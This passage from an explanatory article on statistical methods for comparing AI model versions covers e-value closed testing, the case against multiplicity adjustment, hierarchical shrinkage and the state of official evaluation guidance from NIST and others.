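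Xu and colleagues give an example with e-values of 60, 39 and 11 at α = 0.05. The earlier e-BH procedure can reject k hypotheses if each of their e-values is at least 3/(0.05k), so it rejects two. (Xu and colleagues report one, but 39 is above the 30 required for two.) The closed version rejects all three because each e-value exceeds 6.7, each pair's average exceeds 13.3 and the overall average exceeds 20, which are the thresholds for groups of one, two and three.

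The analyst can instead require familywise control, using the same group averages. A slice then passes only if every group containing it has an average of at least 20. The first two slices pass, but the third, at 11, does not. The analyst may decide after seeing the data whether to report two slices under familywise control or three under FDR control. The expected error under the chosen standard is still at most 0.05.

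After seeing the results, the analyst can also choose among the acceptable lists or choose the FDR level itself. If the level is chosen this way, the false share divided by that level is at most 1 on average. In the example, the third slice may appear with either or both of the others, but not alone, because a list with only that slice would require an e-value of 20. The procedure prevents a developer from taking the weakest entry out of a long list and publishing it alone.

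Xu and colleagues also prove that every procedure with FDR control can be written in this form, much as Sonnemann showed for familywise control. The 1976 principle is a special case, in which E_A is 1/α if the local test rejects the group and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues show that their method improves on both e-BH and the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.

However, e-values give weaker evidence from each slice. One valid e-value for right-or-wrong scores is the probability of the observed split, averaged over all win rates from 0 to 1, divided by its probability under a fair coin. For the 14-to-4 split, it is 4.5. A single test at the 5% level needs an e-value of at least 20, which would take a split of 16 to 2, whereas McNemar's test finds 14 to 4 significant.

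### The case for no adjustment

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers should not adjust for multiple comparisons. Adjustment protects against the possibility that chance explains everything, which he thought a poor starting point for science, and it makes real findings easier to miss. His argument is intuitively appealing for model evaluations, because a developer's French results are the same evidence about French whether or not the developer also tested law. Testing law therefore seems to be no reason to weaken the claim about French.

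In 2021 the psychologist Mark Rubin made the argument more precise by separating three kinds of claim. If an analyst concludes that something changed whenever at least one test is significant, the error rate grows with the number of tests and the analyst must adjust. If the conclusion requires every test to be significant, as in the joint non-inferiority claim, no adjustment is necessary. If the analyst draws a separate conclusion about each slice from that slice's test alone, each conclusion has its own 5% error rate, and Rubin says that no adjustment is necessary in this case either.

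That is correct for a slice someone chose beforehand. A hospital that uses a model only for medical coding can test that slice at 0.05 and ignore the rest. But a release note usually lists the slices with significant results. Suppose 50 of 57 slices are unchanged and the other seven have real differences that the test detects 80% of the time. Uncorrected tests would then produce 2.5 false findings and 5.6 true ones on average, so about 31% of the listed changes would be false. Each test still has a 5% error rate, but that rate applies to all the unchanged slices tested rather than to the slices listed.

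Publishing every p-value largely answers this objection, because readers can look up the slice they care about or correct the whole table themselves. The case for leaving p-values unadjusted is therefore strong when the complete table is published, but weak when only highlights are.

### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman and colleagues object to corrections for another reason. They doubt that any true difference is exactly zero, so they worry less about false rejections than about getting a difference's direction or size badly wrong. They propose a hierarchical model instead, which treats the true differences on all the slices as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. Each slice's estimate then moves towards the overall average (shrinkage), and noisier estimates move further.

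If the common distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and slice i has an observed difference dᵢ with standard error sᵢ, the estimate becomes

(μ/τ² + dᵢ/sᵢ²) / (1/τ² + 1/sᵢ²),

with a standard deviation of 1/√(1/τ² + 1/sᵢ²). When the slices differ little from one another, τ is small and the estimates almost merge, so comparisons between slices rarely reach significance.

Gelman and colleagues tested this in simulations based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects varied little compared with the noise. They compared every pair of schools. With ordinary tests, 7% of the differences were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. At least one difference was significant in 47% of simulations with ordinary tests and in 5% with the model. When the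 true effects varied twice as much, 3% of the differences were significant with the model, and 96% of those had the right sign.

For model versions, shrinkage can support far more claims than familywise control. In the earlier example of 57 subjects that each improve by about 3 points, with a standard error of 2, about two improvements remain significant after Bonferroni correction. Suppose the true improvements vary around 3 points with a standard deviation of 1. Shrinkage then reduces an observed gain of 8 points to an estimated gain of 4.0, and nearly every subject has at least a 97.5% probability of having improved.

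The same calculation can hide a real loss. A subject whose score fell by 2 points gets an estimate of +2.0, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.8, which indicates an improvement. For a typical subject this is sensible, because a fall of 2 points is more likely to be bad luck than a real loss. But a change to the tokeniser, which splits text into units for the language model, might have damaged only one language. That language's change would not come from the same distribution as the rest, and shrinking its estimate towards theirs would hide the damage. A developer can reduce this risk by using a distribution with heavier tails, which shrinks outliers less, or by modelling languages and subjects separately.

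*Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) favours shrinkage but warns that the spread of the true effects is hard to estimate from few comparisons, so eight safety categories may be too few. The probabilities from shrinkage also depend on the assumed distribution of true effects, whereas closed testing's error limit holds for any pattern of true differences.

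Even Gelman and colleagues accept that a classical correction may be reasonable when the true effects are close to zero, as in the study of attractive parents. The differences between a model and its compressed copy may also be close to zero, since the copy is meant to behave like the original. Corrections can still be useful if no difference is exactly zero, because for independent slices the common closed tests also limit errors about direction.

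Evaluators have begun to use hierarchical models. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, fits them to AI evaluation results. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, recommends Bayesian methods and describes a hierarchical version of McNemar's test. The test assumes that each task has its own probability that a discordant item favours one model, and that these probabilities come from a common distribution. Williams uses it mainly to predict which model would do better on a new task of the same kind. The estimates for individual tasks matter more for deciding which existing slices changed.

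### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on AI evaluations covers uncertainty much more than multiplicity. The International Network asks evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or their Bayesian equivalents, and to use power analysis to choose the number of items. Its guidance leaves interpreting results out of scope and sets no rule for multiple comparisons.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark evaluations with a section on analysing and reporting results. In February it announced AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for evaluations. AI 800-3 applies mixed models, which are closely related to hierarchical models, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Neither announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* or *New Report*, mentions multiple comparisons.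 The FDA, by contrast, has a guidance document for drug developers on multiple outcomes.

AI 800-3 does affect what each hypothesis in a family means, because it distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the benchmark's own questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer who tests for benchmark accuracy may therefore find more differences on the same slices, but can claim them only for the benchmark's own questions.
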